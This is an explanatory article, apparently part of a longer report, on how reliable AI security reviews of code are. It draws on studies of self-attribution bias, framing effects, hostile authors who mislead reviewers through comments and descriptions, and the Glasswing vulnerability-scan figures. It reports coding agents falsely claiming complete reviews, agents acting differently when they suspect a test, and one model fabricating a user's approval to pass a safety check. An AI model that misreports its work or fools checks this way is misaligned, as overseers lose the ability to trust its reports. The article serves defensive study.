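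On runs it had not seen, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 across the nine combinations of model and task type, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for recalibrated token probabilities. For DeepSeek-Coder on Python, where recalibration had brought the calibration error close to zero without usefully ranking the runs, the classifier raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.78. Part of the advantage may come from following the run step by step, because a method that tracked token probabilities over the whole run, without access to internal states, had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.80.

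These results are much better than the near-chance figures for stated estimates on SWE-bench Pro, but the models were far smaller and the tasks shorter. Success again meant that the result was correct, whether or not it was secure. The method also requires access to a model's internal states, which a customer of a hosted service normally doesn't have. The shop would have to rely on its vendor to build such a classifier, and would still need changes with known flaws to find out what the classifier's scores mean.

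## What happens when an AI judges its own work

Suppose the shop's developer wrote the order page with Claude and then asks it in the same conversation whether the page is secure. Three separate problems can make the answer too favourable.

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to choose its own output over alternatives, such as an order page it wrote over one a colleague wrote. *Self-attribution bias* is a tendency to rate the same page more favorably because the conversation presents it as the model's own. *Overclaiming* is reporting work the model didn't do, such as saying it tested the page with two customer accounts when it never ran the test.

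### Preferring its own output

Research on self-preference came first. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) credits Panickssery, Bowman and Feng with showing in 2024 that GPT-4 recognises its own text, and that this recognition is linked to a preference for it. Also in 2024, Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and their own text is predictable to them. In 2025, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that models also favour text from closely related models.

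A model's preference for its own work isn't always a mistake, since a strong model's work may be better. However, Khullar and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which most of the harm from self-preference occurred when the model was wrong.

### Rating the same patch as one's own

The colleague at the shop has only one page to accept or reject, so she should worry more about self-attribution bias. To isolate this bias, Khullar and colleagues kept each output fixed and changed where it appeared in the conversation. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest from 2025.

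In the baseline format, the patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, the patch appeared in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

One experiment used SWE-bench, a set of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works. When the model rated patches in a new conversation, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that it ranked a failing patch above a working one about 1 percent of the time. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and to 0.89 in the same-turn format, where the model rated its patch in the same reply and ranked about 11 percent of pairs wrongly. It fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones.

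The 0.99 is probably too optimistic for other work. Kaddour and colleagues also used fresh reviewers, but on harder tasks, and got an AUROC of at most 0.58 in ordinary reviews. A new conversation avoids the drop that Khullar and colleagues measured, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate verdict.

To test security, the researchers planted code comments containing fake requests from the maintainers for something unsafe, such as a query open to SQL injection. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these requests, so every patch was insecure. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

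Because every patch was insecure, this approval rate is a miss rate. Suppose the shop's AI reviewer misses 10 percent of flaws in a new conversation and 50 percent in the conversation where it wrote the code, with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent in both. The likelihood ratio of "safe" is then 9 in the new conversation and 1.8 in the original one. If the prior chance of a flaw is 10 percent, a "safe" verdict in the original conversation lowers it to 5.8 percent instead of 1.2 percent, so the shop needs the engineer's review it could otherwise have skipped.

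In a simulated office where an AI assistant could forward confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Changes this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference to how risky it rated the patch. Average ratings out of 10 usually stayed within half a point, whether the prompt named the model, another model or nobody as the author. The large shifts appeared when the patch was in the conversation as something the model had just produced. A team therefore doesn't need to hide who wrote the code, but it should have the code reviewed in a new conversation.

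Khullar and colleagues found that varying how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating a patch for security risk had no consistent effect on the bias either.

### Why tests on other authors' code mislead

A company testing its reviewer normally collects patches already known to be good or bad, written by people or by other models. It can paste each one into the conversation as if the reviewer had written it, then ask for a rating. Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 for this kind of test, the same as when the reviewer rates the patches in a new conversation. When the reviewer judges patches it wrote itself, the AUROC is 0.89 to 0.92. A cut-off of, say, 7 out of 10 that stopped nearly every bad patch in the test would let more bad patches through in use, because the model rates its own bad patches higher.

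The size of this gap is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about which model did the rating. One passage attributes all these figures to Claude Sonnet 4. According to another, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. In that case, the gap may exist because Claude was the better judge. But when the researchers had the models rate their own and one another's patches, the bias also appeared mainly when a model rated its own.

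The pattern was less clear outside coding. In 200 scenarios involving things like phishing emails and fake virus warnings, the models' ratings shifted even though they had not taken the actions themselves. Khullar and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompts were simple and that they did not study long working sessions.

The shop could easily make the same mistake by measuring its AI reviewer's miss rate only on flaws people planted. If the reviewer will mostly judge code it wrote earlier in the same conversation, the shop should test it on flaws it introduced itself and ask for each verdict in the conversation where it wrote the code.

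### Reports of work that was not done

A developer who hands a task to a coding agent often reads only its final report. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested agents running GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on twenty tasks in the business software of a fictional company, such as filling two orders for office chairs within a deadline and a budget. The agents "almost always reported success", whether or not the result was right. The study was small and gives no exact rate.

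Ivanov and colleagues blame uneven feedback. A coding mistake produces an error message, but breaking a business rule usually doesn't. One task allowed orders only from American vendors. The agent wrote code that checked the vendor's name for words such as "American" or "Northern", and the code ran without an error. The order page has the same problem, since it works when a customer looks up her own order and shows no error when she looks up somebody else's.

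In such cases the agent may not have noticed its failure. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes an agent that sent more than 55 messages while monitoring a stalled training run as if it were working.

Overclaiming is harder to excuse, because the agent's own record contradicts its report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured it in twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents reviewed sets of files in five scenarios, including a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted within what each model could read at once. The researchers checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

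The agent left at least one file unopened in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. In 53 percent of those runs, it claimed in its report that the review was complete, and in another 28 percent it did not mention the gap. The agent opened every file in only 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409, so at most 47 percent of its claims of complete review could have been true.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files, which shows how much these reports concealed.

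| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 77% |

Agents that admitted they had not opened every file missed the most defects, but anyone reading their reports would know to look again. The other three groups together missed 45 percent of defects. A reader who assumed that agents had opened every file unless they said otherwise would have expected those groups to miss 32 percent.

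These rates may be higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues designed long, demanding reviews after finding that simpler ones did not reliably cause overclaiming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them.

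The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them. Some were minor, such as a wrong count of items on a to-do list, but 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. Often the agent had done real work that didn't support the claim. One agent announced that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that had examined the previous version. Another tested a plugin against an imitation of the program it had to run in, then reported that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried the plugin in the real program, it froze.

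### What the developers measure

AI companies now check their own models for false reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the share of training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks shared by several models, the rate was 0.18 percent for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.59 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

That is about 200 times lower than Yang and colleagues' 37 percent, but Anthropic's classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence. Training tasks may also differ greatly from real sessions.

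Another Anthropic test shows how much the definition matters. According to the technology blog Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that 4.6 percent of that model's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The training classifier flagged Sonnet 4.6 in only 0.46 percent of episodes. Fable 5 clearly did better on the summary test, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 39 percent of runs in Smyth and colleagues' reviews.

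Anthropic also had an AI investigator probe Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and reports that the model made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity, the model treated the situation as a test in 35 percent of the audit transcripts and this influenced something it did. The figure rose to 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. If a model reports more honestly when it suspects a test, the audit will overstate how honest it is in ordinary use.

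A false report can also defeat a safety check directly. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied an approving quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic found this kind of behaviour in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs.

Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. OpenAI had earlier traced false claims by its model o3 to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and had begun to reward honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. Even so, when GPT-5.6 models left a review incomplete, they gave a misleading report 94 percent of the time.

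### The case for self-review

An author knows what the code is supposed to do. When discussing the order page, for example, the developer may have said that only the customer who placed an order should see it. A reviewer who never saw that remark might assume that any logged-in user is allowed to see the order.

But the developer can easily pass this knowledge on by copying the requirement into a new conversation. In Khullar and colleagues' test of code correctness, the fresh reviewer received the issue description along with the patch, and its ratings were more accurate than the author's.

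An AI can also report what it meant to build instead of what it built. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study reported that a function "filters out sessions whose IDs are in the main set". The agent had added such a filter and the tests passed, but under one condition the code returned early and the filter had no effect.

The other argument for self-review is that an author can fix what it finds. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then re-examined its code and found that the code threw away every command because each one began with a comment.

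The AI could diagnose the fault in its own work, but only after someone else had shown that there was one. Handling such problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user. Without outside evidence, AIs do much worse with their own work. Siddiq and colleagues' automatic repairs almost never made a flagged program secure, and Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models correct errors in text from elsewhere but overlook identical errors in their own.

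An AI's review of its own work is still useful when it reports a problem. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. If the AI that wrote the order page reports that the page may be unsafe, the shop should take that seriously, but it should give much less weight to a report from the same AI that the page is safe.

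### What a fresh context or a different model repairs

Moving the code to a new conversation is an easy way to avoid self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers may be tempted to ask for the verdict in the original conversation because it is simpler and can reuse earlier computation. That benefit is small compared with a possible drop in the verdict's likelihood ratio from 9 to 1.8.

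A new conversation with the same model doesn't fix the model's other weaknesses. If Claude omitted the ownership check because it rarely accounts for who owns a record, it may miss the omission in review too. The code is also just as predictable to the model as before, so any preference for predictable text remains. A different model may have knowledge that the author lacks and is less likely to favour the author's style, but it can still miss the same problems.

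Neither remedy shows whether the reported work took place. If the author's summary falsely mentions a test with two customer accounts, and the new reviewer believes it, both "safe" verdicts depend on the same false claim. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Subagents are helpers to which the main agent hands parts of a task. When the researchers required six models to use them, the agents were more likely to open every file. But of the reviews that remained incomplete, 83 to 100 percent, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap.

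Catching a false report requires the record of what the agent did. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both the reports and the records, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. With this plain request, it caught 60 percent of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the faithful ones. With a procedure based on the kinds of error the researchers had catalogued, it caught 87 percent and wrongly flagged 2 percent. The likelihood ratio of a pass, meaning how many times as likely a faithful claim was to pass the check as an unfaithful one, rose from 2.4 to 7.5. Some of the gain may come from giving the model the researchers' rules for judging claims, which the plain request left out.

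Such a check could reveal that the test with two accounts never ran. It would not help if the author truthfully reported that it had read every line of the order page and found nothing wrong.

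## How misleading descriptions and hostile authors affect the verdict

A pull request usually comes with a description of what the change does, which an AI reviewer reads along with the code. A *framing effect* occurs when changing the description changes the verdict, even though the code stays the same. AI models show framing effects outside software too. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) cites a study in which AI recommended surgery more often when it saw survival statistics than mortality statistics.

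The shop's developer might describe the order page as "lets customers view their own orders". That is the page's purpose, but the code allows more than that. A reviewer that takes the description as a fact about the code may never look for the missing check.

### The same code under five wordings

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, measured the effect by changing only the wording of the request. They gave 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 patched files, all from open-source projects, to six models. One wording was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the code had a flaw, and two suggested or asserted that it had none. The median file was 707 lines long, and the median patch changed five lines.

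The table compares the neutral wording with the firm assertion that the code had no flaw of the relevant kind. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Flaws detected: neutral | Flaws detected: reassured | Patched files cleared: neutral | Patched files cleared: reassured | Likelihood ratio of "safe": neutral | Likelihood ratio of "safe": reassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
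| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 98.0% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 7.2% | 33.6% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 4.8% | 50.8% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 31.6% | 94.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 4.3% | 45.1% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 12.0% | 28.8% | 2.8 | 2.6 |

With neutral wording, a "safe" verdict from Claude Opus 4.5 would lower a 10 percent chance of a flaw to 3.8 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the same share of patched and vulnerable files safe, 31.6 percent, so its "safe" verdict gave no information about whether a file was vulnerable.

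Reassuring wording made every model miss more flaws, but it hardly changed the likelihood ratios, because the models also cleared more of the patched files. GPT-4o-mini went from flagging almost everything to clearing almost everything, and it could barely tell flawed files from patched ones under either wording. However, out of 100 flawed changes, it would let through about 3 under the neutral wording and 96 under the reassuring one.

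The ratios also stay steady only if safe and unsafe code come with the same reassurance. If the reassurance came only with unsafe files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would clear 4.3 percent of the safe files and 24.5 percent of the unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio would be 0.18, and a "safe" verdict would raise the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to 39 percent. In this experiment the reassurance came from the person asking for the review, and the same claim from the code's author might persuade a model less.

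Milder wording had less effect. A hint that the code was secure lowered the detection rate by less than two percentage points in four of the models, although Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell to 14.6 percent. Haiku also detected fewer flaws after a hint that the code might contain some.

Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 apparent false alarms about patched files and found that 25 percent identified real, unrelated bugs. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5 percent. If that share held for all its warnings, about half of the supposedly safe files were unsafe, and correcting the labels would raise its likelihood ratio from 2.8 to as much as 8.5. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the files it cleared may also contain bugs.

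The models were also sometimes right by accident. Under the neutral wording, Opus 4.5 gave the wrong reason in 46 percent of its correct warnings about vulnerable files, and Haiku did so in 71 percent.

### More willing to warn, but no better at judging

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping the code the same while varying the framing of the task, the verdict of an earlier check, and the reputation of the code's author. For each, they measured the gap in detection between a reassuring and an alarming version, as a share of detection under neutral wording. The gap averaged 33 percent for framing, 24 percent for an earlier verdict and 18 percent for reputation.

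Detection and false alarms rose and fell together, which Shahriar and colleagues compare to a volume knob. Across all the combinations tested on paired C and C++ code, each extra percentage point of detection came with 0.99 points of extra false alarms. For example, after a sentence about the damage a missed flaw could do, GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of flaws and had a false-alarm rate of 89 percent. After a sentence about avoiding needless delays, it found 69 percent and had a false-alarm rate of 67 percent.

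The effect of an earlier verdict matters for second opinions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 73 percent of flaws under neutral wording, 61 percent when told that an automated analysis had marked the code safe, and 89 percent when told that it had marked the code vulnerable. A second reviewer that knows the first one's verdict is therefore less independent than it could be, and the shop should withhold that verdict. (GPT-5.2 went the other way and found fewer flaws after hearing "vulnerable".)

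On the C and C++ code, the supposed author's reputation changed detection by 11 to 46 points in the five open models but by less than five points in the three commercial ones. The largest change in a commercial model in any language was almost ten points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Java. That model's change on C and C++ was small because shifts in opposite directions largely cancelled out. In one comparison, it missed 12 flaws only when the code was attributed to a senior engineer and 15 others only when it was attributed to a junior developer.

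Context generally affected verdicts more when a flaw took reasoning to find than when it had a recognisable pattern. Author reputation shifted verdicts by an average of 17 points for the first kind of flaw and 9 points for the second. The order page's missing check has no recognisable pattern, so a verdict on it may be easier to sway than most.

### Conflicting results on misleading comments

Earlier research found similar biases in AI judges of code, mostly when they judged whether code was correct. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a comment that misdescribed the task cut GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs by 26.7 points. Claims that an expert had written the code made little difference, but a comment reading "correct code" raised the share of faulty Java programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved from 15.2 to 34.5 percent. The model also approved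 more correct programs, but the likelihood ratio of its approval still fell from 4.1 to 2.3. Asking the judge to write test cases first did not remove the bias.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had models choose the better of two pieces of code. Cues in the prompt raised accuracy when they favoured the right answer and lowered it when they favoured the wrong one. Distracting text caused the largest drop in accuracy for a GPT-based judge, from 77 to 63 percent.

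Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that misleading comments had almost no effect on security reviews. Eight models reviewed 100 short vulnerable programs, with and without comments falsely claiming that the code was safe. Detection rates changed by −4 to +5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 95 percent of the flaws without the comments and 94 percent with them.

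The choice of flaws may explain much of the disagreement. Thornton confirmed that conventional static analysis tools could detect every flaw in the set, and most programs were only 15 to 60 lines long. Flaws like these have recognisable patterns, and Shahriar and colleagues found that context had less effect on the detection of such flaws. Thornton also did not measure false alarms or test authors who adapt their comments to the reviewer. His result is good evidence that a false comment seldom hides an obvious flaw from a strong model, but weaker evidence about whether one could hide a missing ownership check in a large codebase.

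### Hiding the author's description

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that a hostile author's text could get nearly all the known vulnerabilities they tried past two widely used review tools. Hiding the pull request's description from the reviewer restored detection in 16 of the 32 affected cases. Also hiding the code comments and the commit message (the note saved with a change) raised that to 28. The tools had accepted the other four even without persuasive text, so framing did not cause those misses.

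More must be hidden from some tools than from others. Removing only the description was enough in 12 of 17 cases for Claude Code but in 4 of 15 for CodeRabbit. Anthropic uses a similar defence in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier approves actions without using the agent's own explanations.

Removing descriptions has a drawback, because honest ones help the reviewer. When Thornton removed all comments, detection by one of DeepSeek's models fell from 93 to 89 percent. Without the developer's description, a reviewer of the order page might not know that customers should see only their own orders. Shahriar and colleagues suggest a compromise that they have not tested. The reviewer would judge security without the description, then use the description separately to judge whether the code does what its author intended.

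Instructions alone are a weaker defence. Shahriar and colleagues told models to ignore the surrounding text, which helped some models but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse. Sovrano and colleagues tried common remedies, such as step-by-step reasoning and warnings about bias, on small models making software engineering decisions, and none significantly reduced any single bias. But stating the relevant good practice before asking for a decision cut sensitivity to biased wording by about half. For the order page, the shop could give the reviewer its rule that only the customer who placed an order may see it, and ask the reviewer to find the line that enforces this rule.

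Another source of information can help. Adding the findings of static analysis tools to the prompt recovered 27 of the 57 misses in Thornton's test, the best result of the four defences he compared. This is close to a best case, because he had chosen flaws that these tools can find.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, built a reviewer called PRGuard that reads the code author's text but treats every claim in it as unverified. If the author comments that another function checks permissions, PRGuard has to find that check in the code. They compared it with CodeRabbit on 14 changes that each lacked a safeguard, such as an ownership check. Each tool blocked nine, but PRGuard identified the real flaw three times as often.

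Naming the real flaw matters because authors respond to what a reviewer reports. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a change accepted an identifier from the user without checking that it belonged to the user's project, much like the order page. A reviewer blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how a page displayed secrets. An honest author could have fixed that problem and resubmitted the change with the dangerous flaw still in it.

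### Authors who can try again

A reviewer's miss rate is an average over some collection of flaws, usually ones that programmers made by accident. A hostile author can look for flaws that the reviewer misses, so the average is a poor guide to whether the reviewer will catch the flaw in the change he submits.

*Strategic Classification* (2015) models this situation as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule for sorting cases, and a player called Contestant, who knows the rule, alters what he submits if the gain exceeds the cost. The ordinary error rate is the chance that the rule's answer $f(x)$ differs from the truth $h(x)$. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) writes the error rate that matters in the game as

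$$P\{h(x)\neq f(\Delta_f(x))\}$$

where $\Delta_f(x)$ is the case as Contestant presents it after responding to the rule. For some kinds of cost, Jury can design a rule that does almost as well as any rule could against such an opponent. But Jury needs features that are expensive to fake, and rewriting a description costs almost nothing. The 2021 paper considers a Jury that keeps its rule secret, in which case Contestant has to estimate the rule from the data he can get.

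An author who can see verdicts in advance has such data. Let $m$ be the reviewer's miss rate on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance that a flawed change passes at least once in $k$ tries is

$$m_k=1-(1-m)^k$$

The shop's reviewer misses 20 percent of flawed changes and clears 90 percent of sound ones. The table assumes that honest authors submit once, that anyone submitting a flawed change keeps trying until it passes, and that the colleague sees only the last verdict.

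| Tries | Chance that a flawed change passes | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Chance of a flaw after "safe", from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.5 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 49% | 1.8 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.3 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.0 | 9.9% |

After ten tries, the verdict is almost worthless, even though the reviewer is as accurate on each try as before. The reviewer would have to miss only 2.2 percent of flaws per try to restore the original ratio of 4.5.

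An author gains less than this by resubmitting the same change, because repeated reviews of it are not independent. Alexopoulos and colleagues took changes that the two tools had rejected and had each one reviewed ten more times, unaltered. Claude Code accepted 4 percent of these repeats and CodeRabbit 8 percent. If the verdicts had been independent, about 36 percent of the changes would have passed Claude Code at least once, and about 59 percent would have passed CodeRabbit. Only 2 of 16 passed Claude Code and 2 of 13 passed CodeRabbit. An author who changes the submission each time may get closer to the figures in the table.

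Much of the damage comes from hiding failed reviews. Suppose the reviewer flags the order page and then clears an identical copy, and its errors are independent. A colleague who sees only the second verdict will put the chance of a flaw at 2.4 percent, but one who sees both should put it at 16 percent. The shop can therefore protect itself by keeping every verdict on a change, including those on withdrawn versions. It can't record tests that an author runs on their own copy of the reviewer, so it also needs a check that the author can't run beforehand.

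### Who submitted the change

The prior and the miss rate in the odds form of Bayes' rule now depend on the author. Suppose the shop accepts changes from strangers, and 20 in every 1,000 come from hostile authors who plant a flaw and get ten independent tries at passing review. The other 980 come from honest people, who make serious mistakes 10 percent of the time and submit once. The reviewer clears 794 sound changes, 20 with accidental flaws and 18 with planted ones. A change the reviewer calls "safe" then has a 4.5 percent chance of being flawed, nearly twice the 2.4 percent for changes from the shop's own staff.

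The expected loss grows much more. Earlier, an accidental flaw cost the shop $50,000 on average, because attackers found and used only one in ten. The attacker already knows where a planted flaw is, so it could cost the full $500,000. The expected loss per cleared change is about $1,200 from accidental flaws and about $10,700 from planted ones, even though planted flaws are slightly rarer. A $400 review by an engineer was barely worthwhile for a trusted colleague's change, but it is clearly worthwhile for a stranger's unless the engineer is very unlikely to spot a deliberately hidden flaw.

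Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that projects could remove AI security review for untrusted contributors, because it may give false confidence. But they would then also lose its warnings about honest mistakes, and the reviewer here catches 78 out of 98 of those. The shop could keep the warnings and still require human review of a stranger's change when the AI's verdict is "safe". A familiar name doesn't prove that the author is trustworthy either, since an attacker may have taken over a colleague's account.

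*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most reported less initial trust in pull requests written by AI, and they gave weight to the expertise of the person who had prompted it. These are self-reports, and practice may differ. The colleague is the right person to adjust for the source. If the AI reviewer also goes easier on authors with a good reputation, and she then assumes less risk for the same reason, she counts that reputation twice.

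## What AI scans of real software find and what they leave

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real software such as a browser, so a scan can't directly show what share of them an AI missed. But people can check the AI's warnings by trying to reproduce the flaws it reports.

### How many warnings turn out to be real

The largest set of checked warnings comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched the project in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source projects.

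Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first results in May. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real, and 1,094 (62.4 percent) to be both real and of high or critical severity. One of the real flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge a certificate and host a fake bank website that looked legitimate.

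A warning with a 90 percent chance of being right is well worth an engineer's time, but its severity rating deserves less trust. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

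Anthropic estimated that the 6,202 findings contained nearly 3,900 real vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The estimate assumes that the unreviewed findings are as likely to be correct as the reviewed ones. The May post does not explain how the firms chose which findings to assess, and if they started with the most convincing, a smaller share of the rest will be correct.

These percentages measure precision, which doesn't count the flaws that a scan misses.

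### The dispute over Anthropic's figures

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) questioned the May results. He found it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing the details.

Anthropic's reason, given in the May post, was the industry's custom of keeping a new vulnerability secret for about 90 days, or until some weeks after a patch appears, so that attackers can't use it before people update. Anthropic also addressed why only 75 of an estimated 530 serious flaws reported had been patched. It said that most of the 90-day windows were still open, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and volunteers were already overloaded.

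Anthropic also partly answers Schneier by publishing a ledger. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, the ledger shows a hash, a fingerprint computed from the full text. When Anthropic later releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has changed it. A match proves that the finding existed in that form when the hash was published, but not that the flaw is real.

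The security company VulnCheck has checked the ledger several times. Its November review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 had entries in the ledger. Of those entries, 217 were marked "fixed", 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. VulnCheck asked how the share of findings confirmed as real could have risen to 94.2 percent when duplicates and withdrawals far outnumbered fixes.

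Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck took the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first, but the term doesn't mean that. A withdrawn entry may be a retracted mistake, a known issue, or an entry that Anthropic edited and listed again. Even if all 419 withdrawn entries were mistakes, they would make up about 6 percent of the ledger.

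The count of fixes also depends on what is counted as fixed. VulnCheck's review counted only findings with the status "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's own dashboard, which lists 629 patched findings. Even 629 is only 12 percent of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Slow patching shows that maintainers are short of time, and is weak evidence that the warnings were wrong.

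VulnCheck has a stronger case for doubting how much the 94.2 percent covers. Anthropic (2026) reports on the dashboard that outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, which leaves about 83 percent of all findings unreviewed. The confirmed group also includes bugs somebody had already reported and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model. Anthropic calls the figure only a proxy for impact and concedes that the firms may have misjudged some findings.

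Most of the 5,276 ledger entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn have probably not been validated, though Poireault (2026) describes them that way in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check.

### What curl's maintainers received

Until recently, open-source maintainers knew AI security reports mainly as a nuisance. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that these reports did so much damage because anyone could easily ask a model to find a "problem" in some code, but a maintainer needed a lot of time to show that a plausible report was wrong. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers used to get "mostly slop" from AI, but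 argues that they now get high-quality reports.

Curl is a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described five findings from Mythos that were labelled as confirmed. Hours of checking showed that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

Stenberg later received 45 more reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of them by November. It had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet decided on nine. So 24 percent of the decided reports were right. Once curl decides on the other nine, the figure for all 34 will be between 18 and 44 percent, far below 94.2 percent.

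Part of the gap comes from who judges the findings. A security firm may confirm that a bug is real, while a maintainer who knows how people use the software may decide that it does no harm. Curl may also have few serious flaws left, which would lower precision, as in the earlier example of 1,000 changes. If so, a clean scan of curl would be fairly believable, but mainly because a serious flaw was unlikely before the scan.

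*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security tester, calls the curl result real but not decisive, because Firefox and Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite pattern. curl is also only one project, with 34 published reports. Even so, Cornelißen reports that since late October its maintainers have accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

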